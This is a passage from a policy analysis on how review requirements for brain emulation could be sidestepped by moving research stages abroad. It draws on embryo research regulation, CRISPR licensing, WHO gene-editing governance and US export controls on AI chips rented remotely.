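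For laboratories and clinics that work together, the burden is mostly paperwork and delay, which is milder than the threat of prison that German scientists faced. They can also find out in advance whether a transfer is lawful. A similar condition on emulation would bind whoever holds the brain tissue or the scan. A brain bank, for example, could release either one to a foreign team only if that team had passed an independent review. This would not cover material that the team collected itself, and a scan is easy to copy once it has left the country. Governments already restrict exports of advanced AI chips, but chips are physical objects and much harder to copy.

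### Controlling what comes back

An import rule lets a country respond to foreign work without judging the person who did it. Skene notes that the Australian government could bar the scientist in her example from using the British cells in Australia, even though making them in Britain was not a crime. She adds that countries rarely do this except for safety reasons, as with genetically modified organisms.

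Germany is the main exception. Its rule originated in 2000, when Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation to fund work on embryonic stem cells from abroad. The law banned making such cells in Germany but did not mention importing them. According to Taupitz, in *The German Stem Cell Act*, some people read this as permission and others as an oversight. In January 2002 parliament considered a complete ban, a fairly open system in which a commission would approve imports, and a stricter system meant to prevent the use of any more embryos. It chose the third, with the cut-off date.

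Taupitz separates two reasons for restricting a product. One is to stop demand at home from causing harm abroad, which the cut-off date does. The other is disapproval of how the product was made, which is why the act also excludes lines from cloned embryos and from embryos that a couple rejected after genetic testing. Taupitz thinks these extra conditions are hard to justify under a constitution that protects freedom of research, because a state is less responsible for what happens abroad than at home. But Chan (2016), in *Research Translation and Emerging Health Technologies*, warns that a country that takes the benefits of research while leaving the ethical burdens to others may be unjust, or even complicit.

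A German researcher who grows an old embryonic stem cell line harms no further embryo, but if an imported emulation can suffer, each new run may repeat the suffering. Because any such harm would occur at home, the home country could require a permit to run an emulation on its territory, wherever the program came from, and ask for proof of review before granting one. It would not need to justify applying its laws to conduct abroad.

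Outputs such as recordings, test results and drug data are more like cell lines, because any harm has already happened by the time they arrive. The argument about demand would still apply. If companies could not use results from unreviewed emulations, fewer would pay for them.

European law on cosmetics is a useful model. Since 2013 the European Union has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals to meet its rules, even if the tests took place elsewhere. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that companies also may not use animal tests carried out for other markets to prove to European authorities that a product is safe. A company can still do those tests and sell the product in Europe if it proves safety another way.

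A drug regulator that refused results from unreviewed emulations would leave a similar gap. A company might secretly run an emulation to choose the most promising of a thousand compounds, then test that one by ordinary methods and submit only those tests. The regulator would have no reason to ask how the company had found it. Import inspectors would also have more trouble tracing emulations than stem cells, which a laboratory can identify from their DNA, because a developer could retrain a copied emulation until its origin was hard to prove.

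## Which parts of a brain emulation project could move to another country?

The controls that have worked best on embryo research apply to something in a known place, such as a licensed clinic or a freezer of cells. A brain emulation project also starts with physical things, an animal and then its preserved brain, but it ends with a computer file. Whether a team could avoid a required review by going abroad therefore depends on which stage it needs to move. No team appears to have tried this, so any rating of how easily each stage could move is inferred from the equipment, skilled people and data it needs.

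### Live recording and tissue preparation

Recording from a living brain is about as hard to move to another country as any other animal experiment. A team needs animals, a place to keep them legally, people who can operate on them, and electrodes or a specialised microscope. The human-monkey embryo work took place in Kunming largely because a laboratory there had the monkeys and the methods, and a team would probably choose where to record from a monkey's brain for similar reasons. Recording single neurons in people is even harder to move. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it happens only in clinical settings, so a team would need a hospital and its patients.

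Recordings of brain activity are easy to send abroad. A two-hour session of calcium imaging, which films neurons lighting up as they become active, produces between 500 gigabytes and 2 terabytes of raw data. A steady connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is fast but within reach of a research institution, would transfer 2 terabytes in 27 minutes.

Public archives already hold around 100,000 hours of neural recordings that anyone can use. But experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5 percent of all existing data is public in any form, and recordings matched to a connectome from the same animal are exceptionally rare. A team that could not get permission to record could practise on the public data but would struggle to build a good emulation from it.

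Tissue preparation needs less equipment but a great deal of skill. Technicians routinely cut a fixed brain into slabs about 1 millimetre thick, but larger brains are harder to cut cleanly. Mistakes are serious because an axon (the long fibre that carries a neuron's output) only 1 millimetre long can pass through 50,000 successive images, and a lost section can make it impossible to follow.

Fixed brain tissue stays preserved, so scientists can take as long as they like to image it, and a fixed brain is small enough to send by courier. A team could therefore send the brain to an existing imaging centre in a permissive country and receive the data, rather than build a centre there. American stem cell scientists did something similar when they worked with foreign partners who derived the cells.

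### The microscopes

Imaging is currently the hardest stage to move. An advanced electron microscope for mapping connectomes costs $500,000 to $10 million to set up, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. Only a few facilities worldwide have several of the fast models.

Zanichelli and colleagues work through the example of imaging a mouse brain. Its volume is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are each 10 nanometres across. The fastest microscopes split their electron beam into 91 smaller ones and can average about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for stoppages. Twenty of them running day and night would need about four years. A team that wanted to image the brain outside its own regulator's reach would have to buy twenty of these microscopes or persuade one of the few suitable facilities to give up years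 of microscope time.

Expansion microscopy could reduce this obstacle. Scientists embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which lets an ordinary light microscope pick out details that were previously too small. In 2025 a group led by Tavakoli used this method to map connections in pieces of mouse brain with a standard, relatively inexpensive microscope. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years for a whole mouse brain. But many biology departments own such a microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect faster optics to make the method competitive with electron microscopy. If they are right, imaging could eventually move abroad almost as easily as other laboratory work.

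X-ray imaging would be harder to move to another country because it generally needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Synchrotrons cannot be moved, and scientists already compete for time on them. But the method is less developed than the other two, so it may never become the main way to map brains.

### Image files and finished models

Images of a mouse brain at this resolution would take up about 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes. A human brain has roughly 1.2 billion trillion voxels, so at 2 bytes each its images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or 2,400 exabytes. By one estimate, the world's digital storage in 2025 totals about 16 zettabytes, so the images of one human brain would fill about 15 percent of it.

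Nobody would store the images in that form. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human connectome would need between 1 petabyte (a thousand terabytes) and 100 exabytes (100,000 petabytes), depending on compression. At 10 billion bits a second, sending 1 petabyte would take about nine days, and sending 100 exabytes would take about 2,500 years.

Existing software can shrink images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons, which would reduce the images of a human brain to about 19 exabytes. The low estimate of 1 petabyte would require shrinking the original images more than two million-fold, so it probably refers to data reduced mostly to the wiring.

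A finished model is far smaller than the images it was built from. The fly model that Eon used has about 50 million synapses. If the file stores each one in 8 bytes, four for the receiving neuron and four for the connection's strength, the wiring takes up about 400 megabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

| Data | Size | Time to send at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fly model, wiring only | 400 megabytes | A third of a second |
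| Mouse model, as held in memory | 1–2 terabytes | 13–27 minutes |
| Human connectome, low estimate | 1 petabyte | 9 days |
| Mouse images, compressed 128-fold | 7.8 petabytes | 72 days |
| Mouse images, uncompressed | 1 exabyte | 25 years |
| Human images, compressed 128-fold | 19 exabytes | 475 years |
| Human connectome, high estimate | 100 exabytes | 2,500 years |

A well-funded project could use many connections at once or ship disks, so these transfer times are not an absolute barrier. Compressed images of a mouse brain would fit on about 260 disks of 30 terabytes each, which would fill a few crates. The 100 exabytes for a human brain would take more than three million of these disks. Raw images of a human brain would therefore probably stay near the microscopes, though someone determined enough could move a mouse's abroad.

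Finished models of flies and mice would be very easy to move to another country, but it is less certain that a human model would be. If each of about 86 billion neurons needed as much memory as in the mouse estimate, the human model would occupy 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes and take two or three weeks to send. A more detailed model could be much larger.

### Reconstruction

Tracing the neurons takes computing power and human labour. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that most of the processing for a human brain would happen in a data centre beside the microscopes. Imaging a whole human brain in a year would produce about 600 trillion bits per second before compression, which would be impractical to send over long distances.

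Proofreading can still move abroad even if the images don't. Correcting the reconstruction of one neuron's nearby branches in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this costs $400 if a project outsources the work at $10 an hour. At such prices, proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost $1 billion or more. Proofreaders look at a small part of the images at a time and can do so from anywhere over the internet. A ban on exporting the images would therefore not stop a foreign team from helping with the reconstruction unless it also covered remote access.

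Automation may soon reduce the need for these workers. PATHFINDER, a system described in 2025, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the speedup holds for other data, a project would depend less on cheap labour abroad, and a small team could do work that now needs hundreds of people.

### Fitting and running the model

To fit a model, a team needs the wiring data, the recordings, computers and people who know how to build such models. The wiring data and recordings can be sent over a network, and the people can log in to the computers from home. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much computing fitting a model would take, because the amount varies so much with the model, the data and the method.

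Fitting a model normally involves running it repeatedly. The simulated neurons would already be firing at this stage, even though a team could describe its work abroad as preparation and reserve the word "running" for the finished product. If an emulation can suffer, it might suffer during fitting.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that running a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail turns out to matter. Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train AI, can theoretically perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10^18 higher-precision operations a second, so the top of the range would need more than 500 billion El Capitans. The range is too wide to show whether someone could run a human emulation in a rented office or nobody could run one at all.

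Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down with two scenarios. In the simpler one, each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, and each synapse's response rises and fades in a fixed way. In the more complex one, each neuron has five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use. They count the arithmetic operations in each model and multiply by the number of neurons and synapses in each animal.

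In both scenarios, a fly brain fits on one modern graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for AI. A mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second, which one new chip could manage, but it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The chip that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so the memory would take four to seven chips. A human brain would require a cluster on the scale of the largest AI systems. One research group has used 14,000 GPUs for a simplified model the size of a human brain.

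The more complex scenario leaves out glial cells, the chemicals that modulate whole circuits, and lasting changes to synapses, so the resulting emulation could not form new memories. Real performance also depends on how quickly chips can exchange data, which has improved much more slowly than the speed of their arithmetic. A realistic mouse emulation might therefore need many more than seven chips. That would still be a small order for a commercial data centre, and the customer could use the chips remotely.

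The ratings in this table are judgements based on those requirements.

| Stage | Equipment | Specialists | Data or material to move | Ease of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live recording | Animal facility or hospital, microscopes, electrodes | Surgeons and physiologists | Up to 2 terabytes for a two-hour session | Hard, though the results travel easily |
| Tissue preparation | Modest | Few people with the skill | A fixed brain | Fairly easy |
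| Imaging | Rare and costly microscopes | Few | Exabytes for a mammal | Very hard for now |
| Reconstruction | Data centre, preferably near the microscopes | Software engineers and proofreaders | Images, or remote access to them | Hard for the data, easy for the labour |
| Fitting | Rented chips, in unknown numbers | Few | Recordings and wiring | Easy |
| Running | One chip for a fly, several for a mouse, thousands for a human | Hardly any once the model works | 400 megabytes for a fly, terabytes for a mouse | Very easy for a fly or mouse |

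In embryo research, moving the restricted step abroad usually meant finding a clinic or laboratory with trained staff. John Zhang needed a clinic in Guadalajara even to place an embryo in a womb. But if a country restricted running emulations, a team could keep its animals, microscopes and staff at home and rent a few chips abroad to run them.

### Connectomes that nobody can recall

Restrictions on maps of the fly brain would come too late. Several complete maps are public, including one of a male's central nervous system that a software engineer connected to a video game. If its publishers took the file down, copies would remain on other people's computers.

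No one has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain, and the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is only about 0.2 percent of the whole. Whoever completes the first full map will decide whether to publish it, and they won't be able to reverse that decision once the map is public.

Secrecy would have drawbacks too. Public fly maps have let scientists around the world check each other's work and build on it without paying for a new map. Keeping a mouse map private would slow medical research that has nothing to do with emulation. It would also leave one organisation with the only means of making an emulated mouse.

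Finished models raise the same issue, but companies often have a commercial reason to keep them private. The Commerce Department recently told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off access to the models. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says it is unclear whether existing law covers people who use a model remotely without receiving a copy. While a company holds the only copies of a model, a government can order it to restrict access, but once the model is public, no one controls access to it.

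### Chinese companies and rented chips

AI developers have already worked under rules that restrict hardware but not its remote use. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but for years its rules did not generally cover renting time on those chips remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014.

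A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses on lawfully renting them out. Renting abroad is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, because the company trains the same model on the same kind of chip and only the legal treatment differs.

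Huang and Lin (2025) reported the best-known case in *The Wall Street Journal* article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to build an AI model at a Malaysian data centre, where their employer had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips, and take the model home. Malaysia's government said that June that it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

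News outlets disagree about how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin wrote that "the drives contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means the total across all 60 drives. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took it to mean 80 terabytes on each drive and calculated a total of 4.8 petabytes. The smaller figure is much more likely, because it implies 1.3 terabytes a drive, a common size, and no hard disk on sale in early 2025 held close to 80 terabytes. The engineers probably carried about a twelfth of the lowest estimate of the data in a human connectome.

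Headlines about smuggling are also misleading. The American restrictions applied to the chips, which never left Malaysia, and not to the "smuggled data" mentioned in OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Tom's Hardware itself wrote that the companies were avoiding the controls without technically breaking them.

The Malaysian case was one of many. IAPS estimates that remote rental could increase Chinese companies' access to advanced computing by about 60 percent in 2026. This assumes that they rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, as reports suggest, and implies that they would have the equivalent of about 1.1 million without renting. The reports could be wrong, but renting even half the reported amount would leave a large gap in a policy meant to limit China's computing power.

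### How the United States responded

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clear authority over remote access to controlled items. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, where the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act would not itself prohibit anything, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

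An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. The new one was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July 2026. Freshfields thought at the time that it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

The Senate's text is narrower, covering governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only when they rent basic computing infrastructure. IAPS points out that a company could train the same model through a managed service, in which the provider runs more of the software, and recommends covering that too. The House text appears to cover ordinary online software, which could let the government control access to AI models as well as chips. Lawmakers would face the same choice with emulation, since a team might rent bare chips, use a managed service, or pay a foreign company to run the emulation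 and send back the results.

BIS began asking exporters about remote users in January 2026, before the Senate voted, when it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the new requirements, which include naming intended remote customers in certain countries and describing how the buyer of the chips will screen its own customers.

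A broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said that its purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, in any country, will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems like those of online shops and social media.

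The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for those countries to buy chips.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule measures a "significant" volume by adding up the processing power that a data centre provides to the companies in question, and sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large customer's work among linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving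 such customers after it has received the chips. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

In the rule, BIS put a condition on supplying chips, which it already controlled, to influence what foreign data centres do with them. The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. A Malaysian operator may be outside the reach of American police, but it has a reason to comply because it will want to buy the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable", so companies may challenge the rule.

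The United States took four years to get from the first chip controls to this rule, even though both parties considered the matter urgent. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and it is too early to tell whether the rule works.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chip controls restrict who may use large amounts of computing power, whereas a review gate for emulation would restrict what anyone may use it for. A Boston company could run an emulated mouse in a Malaysian data centre without review and not breach the November rule, however much the mouse might suffer. The company's American headquarters would even make it easier to send chips to the data centre.

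The exemption for recommender systems shows that a chip rule can depend partly on what the chips are used for. But someone has to find out what the customer is doing, and an emulation would be harder to recognise than an online shop. A data centre operator would see neuroscience software running on a few chips, much like the simulations laboratories already run for ordinary research.

Small emulations also use too little computing power to attract attention. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units of total processing performance with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 units each. At that rate, the new limit of 12 million units is about 760 GPUs. The Malaysian servers would probably have exceeded it, since such servers often hold eight GPUs each, which would make about 2,400 in total. An emulated mouse that needed seven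 GPUs would use less than 1 percent of the limit, and a fly about a tenth of 1 percent.

Lowering the limit would not help much. A limit low enough to catch one emulated mouse would also cover many universities, hospitals and small companies that use a few chips for other purposes, and one low enough to catch an emulated fly would cover anyone with a single high-end GPU. The team could also accept a slower emulation and run it on a conventional server with enough memory, without using any controlled chips.

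Computing power would be a better warning sign for large-scale emulation. Running a thousand mouse emulations at once would take 4,000 to 7,000 of the chips in the memory estimate, several times the November limit. A human emulation might also stand out if it needs anything like the 14,000 GPUs used for the simplified model. Regulators would still have to ask the operator what its customer was running, and they would need a law that covered emulation.

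The United States also has leverage that a country worried about emulations would lack. Foreign data centres depend on chips made with American technology, so BIS can threaten to cut off their supply. The closest equivalent in brain emulation is the small number of fast microscopes. A country that controlled all of them could delay the first connectome of a mouse brain, but it would have no such leverage over a team that already had a copy, because that team would no longer need a microscope.

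## How could review gates for emulation be made hard to sidestep?

No country, funder or university appears to have set up a review gate for brain emulation, so every design for one is untested. The history of embryo research can only suggest how people might get around one. Suppose an independent committee had to approve any project before the team ran an emulated mammal. The committee might ask how many copies the team planned to run, whether it had left out the pain circuits, and what result would make it stop. A team that wanted to avoid those questions could try any of the five routes that embryo researchers and clinics have used.

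| Route | Design choice | Biological case that suggests it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the funder | Cover private as well as public money | American laboratories replaced federal grants with private and state money | Without a statute, a company with its own money is free to ignore it |
| Move the restricted step | Put the gate at the stage that is hardest to move | John Zhang did the difficult egg work in New York and moved only the embryo transfer | Imaging becomes cheap, or someone publishes a complete map |
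| Move the people | Attach duties to the organisation and its staff wherever they work | Rice University held that its conduct rules applied to a professor's work in China | Staff resign, or the founders start a new company abroad |
| Move the customer | Put conditions on brain tissue and data that travel with them | British clinics may export embryos only on the HFEA's terms | The customer has the scan made abroad, or copies escape |
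| Rename the activity | Define the activity by what the model does | Sweden's definition by origin leaves out embryo models | A team stops just short of the definition, or never tests its model |

### Closing the five routes

Covering research regardless of who funds it requires a statute, like the British one under which the HFEA licenses embryo research. Few specialists want a statute on digital minds yet. The nearest substitute is for the main public and private funders to adopt the same condition, but this would not bind a company that did not need their funding. In embryo editing, some of the work already happens in start-ups such as Origin Genomics, which Stein (2026) profiled in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

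Imaging is currently the hardest stage to move to another country, because few facilities have fast enough microscopes. A country with such microscopes could require teams to apply to a review committee before imaging a complete mammalian brain. The committee would have little to judge, because nobody would have built a model yet, but it could approve the scan on condition that nobody ran a model made from it without a second approval. Most scans will serve ordinary neuroscience, so teams with no plans to build an emulation could submit a short declaration instead of going through a full review. This gate would lose its value if expansion microscopy let any biology department map a brain, or once a complete map was public.

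A rule could require an organisation to get approval before it, a subsidiary or a contractor runs an emulation anywhere. A university can impose this requirement through its staff rules, and a funder through its contracts, without any law that reaches abroad. A government could impose it on companies based in its territory and identify them by their ultimate parent, as the American chip rule of November 2026 does. Michael Deem's case shows the limits of this approach, because Rice University learned of the work too late and had power over him only while he was on its staff.

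Conditions attached to data would work like the HFEA's export rules for embryos. A brain bank could release tissue, or a laboratory its images, only to recipients who agreed to have any emulation reviewed and to bind the next recipient in the same way. Laboratories already pass on biological materials under a standard contract, the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement, which could include such a clause. But a contract binds only the people who sign it. If one recipient leaks the file, the owner can sue that recipient but has no contract with anyone who downloads the copy.

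A definition based on what the model does could, for example, cover any model that reproduces the activity of individual neurons in recordings the team did not use to build it, whether the team calls it an emulation or a digital twin. However, nobody can know whether a model passes this test without running the model, and a team could stay outside the definition by never making the comparison. The rule would therefore also have to cover models intended to pass the test, as judged from the team's plans and from features such as the number of neurons and the accuracy of the wiring. Teams would need quick rulings on doubtful cases, not the years that the Australian researchers waited for a blastoid licence. The committee should probably have a deadline, after which the team may go ahead if it has received no ruling.

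### Funders and journals

A grant contract applies wherever the grantee works, so a funder can set terms for an experiment that its own government could not regulate. After the He Jiankui affair, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked 18 experts how to govern gene editing in humans. The resulting framework, *Human genome editing* (2021), includes funding among tools that range from treaties to training courses. It observes that one large national funder may effectively govern almost a whole field within its country. It also notes that refusing public money can either discourage private funders from entering the field or drive the research into business, where the government sees less of it. American stem cell research fits the second description better, since donors and states replaced much of the missing money. A funder that wants influence over emulation would therefore do better to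 fund the work with conditions than to refuse to support it.

Journals can refuse to publish work that had no review. Leading journals already ask authors to show that they registered their clinical trials, met standards for animal research or followed the stem cell society's guidelines. WHO's experts thought such requirements would deter researchers who want recognition from their peers, as most academics do. But researchers can bypass journals by posting a preprint, issuing a press release or speaking at a conference. Some preprint servers now screen submissions automatically for ethical problems, but the experts thought it undesirable to control what people say at conferences.

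Start-ups depend on journals even less. Eon Systems announced its virtual fly with a video and a post on its own website. A journal's refusal also comes after the experiment. *Nature* never published the paper that He Jiankui's team submitted, but the twins had already been born. Refusal can also suppress useful evidence. If journals had turned away the Greek trial of mitochondrial replacement because British law would have forbidden it, doctors in Newcastle would have known less about the risk to their own patients. A journal could instead publish unreviewed emulation work and prominently label it as unreviewed, though that would be a weaker deterrent.

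### Ethical clauses in patent licences

A patent owner can license an invention on condition that licensees do not use it for certain purposes. The best-known example comes from the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that owns important patents on CRISPR gene editing. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of its agreements. In 2014 Editas Medicine, which received exclusive rights to develop treatments, agreed not to modify human embryos, eggs or sperm for any purpose, or animal cells in order to grow organs for people. In 2016 the seed company Monsanto agreed not to use the technology for seeds that grow into sterile plants, for research aimed at selling tobacco products, or for gene drives, which spread an altered gene rapidly through a wild population.

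The Broad Institute has made this a general policy. Its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* reserves the right to prohibit uses that current science and "societal consensus" would make irresponsible. Its *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* repeats the bans on gene drives and sterile seeds. According to its *Licensing gene editing systems*, the institute has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014 but does not license the technology for human germline editing, which makes changes that children could inherit.

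Guerrini and colleagues see several advantages in using patent licences rather than legislation to restrict research. A single owner can act without waiting for a consensus, a court can enforce the terms, and the restriction ends with the patent, which gives legislators time to decide. But they recognise that a restricted licence sells for less, and that patent owners may not want to act as ethicists for the rest of the world. WHO's experts called this kind of governance efficient but "certainly not democratic". They recalled someone who tried in the 1990s to patent a creature made from human and chimpanzee embryos, purely to stop anyone from making one.

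There is little evidence that such clauses stop a determined person. The Broad Institute's ban on germline editing was years old when He Jiankui edited embryos in Shenzhen. Patents apply only in the countries that grant them, so a clinic can set up where the patent owner has none. The institute also requires no written licence for academic and non-profit research, so a university laboratory may never have agreed to the ban. The clauses probably do more to restrain established companies, which have investors and reputations to protect and can expect the patent owner to notice a breach.

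In brain emulation, the companies that make the fastest microscopes may have more influence than any patent owner. These microscopes are so costly to maintain that many customers will depend on the maker long after the sale. A maker could require customers, in its service contracts, to declare any plan to image a whole mammalian brain. This would burden honest customers very little, but no maker appears to have done it, and one that did might lose customers to a competitor. There is a precedent for requiring disclosure instead of forbidding the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to enforce patents on gene drives against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues.

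### What the WHO proposed and what it built

The WHO published its framework in July 2021 with a companion volume of recommendations, *Human Genome Editing* (2021). Its experts considered a permanent international body but thought no single organisation could govern the field, so they recommended a continuing process instead. They also wanted the WHO's director-general to state that gene editing research should take place only in countries with their own policy and oversight, and they asked the WHO to help countries that had neither.

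Two of the experts' recommendations, on a public registry and on protected reporting, would be especially relevant to emulation. A registry lets outsiders see a project before it is finished. The WHO had already opened a pilot registry for clinical trials of gene editing in August 2019. Stem cell clinics had abused similar registries to make their treatments look like approved trials, so the experts wanted proof of ethics approval before the registry listed a trial, a small committee to flag worrying entries, and a separate registry for laboratory research on embryos.

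The reporting channel was a response to the sixty or so people He Jiankui had confided in. The experts wanted a confidential way to raise concerns, an open procedure for investigating them, and protection for people who raised them. The WHO would receive the reports at first and pass each one to whichever regulator, university, journal or funder could act on it. UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reported that the WHO would bring people together to develop the channel.

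Little of this appears to exist five years later. WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* still describes covering laboratory research on embryos as a second phase that has yet to begin. Nobody can register a trial there directly. The WHO's answers to users' questions explain that it filters other registries by keyword and can miss trials that use different words. Its overview page, *Human genome editing*, lists the registry, a 2019 policy statement and the committee's reports as results of the work, but no reporting channel. The experts had also asked for a review of progress to begin within three years, and the WHO does not appear to have published one. They had foreseen the problem, warning against giving the organisation tasks without the money to carry them out.

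The 2019 policy statement may have had some effect. That July the WHO's director-general asked regulators not to approve any clinical use of germline editing. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, had been saying publicly that he planned to follow He Jiankui, and in October the Russian health ministry announced that it would not approve his plans. The WHO's experts wrote that its call "was heeded". But the ministry also cited restrictions in a 2012 decree, so it might have refused anyway, and Rebrikov had been unable to find couples willing to take part in his original plan.

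He Jiankui registered his gene editing trial only after the twins were born, so teams should enter an emulation project in a registry before they run the model. The committee that approves the project should be the one to post the approval, so that a forged document like the one in Shenzhen would have no matching entry.

### Neural organoids and the Asilomar meeting

Researchers who grow human brain tissue in dishes face a question much like the one about emulations. Neural organoids are small balls of tissue grown from stem cells that organise themselves into brain-like structures. They can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journal editors met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for altered DNA fifty years earlier. The conference's full report, *Toward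 Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, appeared in September 2026.

Participants thought that present organoids are unlikely to be conscious, but that nobody can test them for consciousness. They agreed that the field urgently needs continuous monitoring. Ethics committees review one project at a time, and one working group pointed out that nobody knows how much of this research is happening. The stem cell society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and the guidelines require only that researchers report work on organoids kept in a dish. A monitoring body would follow publications, conferences and funding, and keep in touch with laboratories about unpublished results.

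Some participants proposed review triggers, combinations of size, complexity and function at which a project would need a full ethical review. They suggested comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are known and watching for signs such as sustained rhythmic activity. The meeting set no thresholds and left that to continuing academic work.

Review triggers might be easier to apply to emulations than to organoids, because a computer can record every simulated neuron, while electrodes sample only some of an organoid's neurons. But a trigger set at the size of a bee's brain would exclude a fly emulation with about 140,000 neurons, and some people would object.

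Most working groups wanted guidance rather than binding rules, and "light touch" was a common phrase. They listed bureaucracy, excessive breadth and lack of money among the ways their system could fail. They suggested that funders, journals and professional societies could make compliance a condition of grants, publication and membership, but did not work out the details. The meeting did not choose between a new organisation and an existing one. As a next step, it recommended a two-to-three-year process to draft guidelines, build the monitoring and design a permanent structure.

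One participant drew a lesson from gene editing, where "few, if any, organizations are devoting continuing attention to this topic". The WHO's unfinished projects support that view. A monitoring body for emulation would need funding for many years before there was much to monitor, and such funding is hard to raise.

### One mouse brain, three countries

Suppose a company with private investors is based in country A. It records brain activity in a living mouse there, then preserves the brain and images it at a university that bought its microscopes with public grants. Contractors in country B trace the neurons over the internet. The company then rents seven chips in country C and runs the finished emulation there. Only A regulates emulation, and the table compares three rules it might adopt.

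| Rule in country A | Imaging in A | Tracing in B | Running in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial rule: approval to run an emulation in A | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Funding condition: approval for projects that use public grants | Covered, because of the microscopes | Covered only if the university's terms extend to it | Covered only if the university's terms extend to it |
| Fuller design: all five choices | Needs approval | Contractors must accept conditions on the images | Needs a second approval |

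The territorial rule fails completely, although A's ordinary animal welfare law would still protect the living mouse. If C had the same rule, the company would rent chips in another country.

The funding condition applies only because the company uses the university's microscopes, so the company could avoid it by buying its own. Twenty microscopes would cost about $200 million at the top of the current price range, which a rich company might be able to afford when a small one could not.

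Under the fuller design, the company must apply to a committee before it images the brain. The committee approves the scan and requires a second application before anyone runs the emulation. The company must bind its contractors in B to the same terms. Because it is based in A, the company itself must also get approval before running the emulation in C. If it ran the emulation without approval, A could fine it or bar it from using the university's microscopes, without any help from C's police.

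The company could still avoid review by moving its headquarters before it began and building an imaging centre in C. That would cost money and take years. An engineer could also leave with a copy of the model and run it from C. The company could sue for theft, but the emulation would already be running.

### A resident team with public data

The hardest team to oversee would be one already based in a country without review gates and working from a brain map that anyone could download. It would not need to relocate or relabel its work to avoid review. This is already possible with a fly brain, but not yet with a mouse brain.

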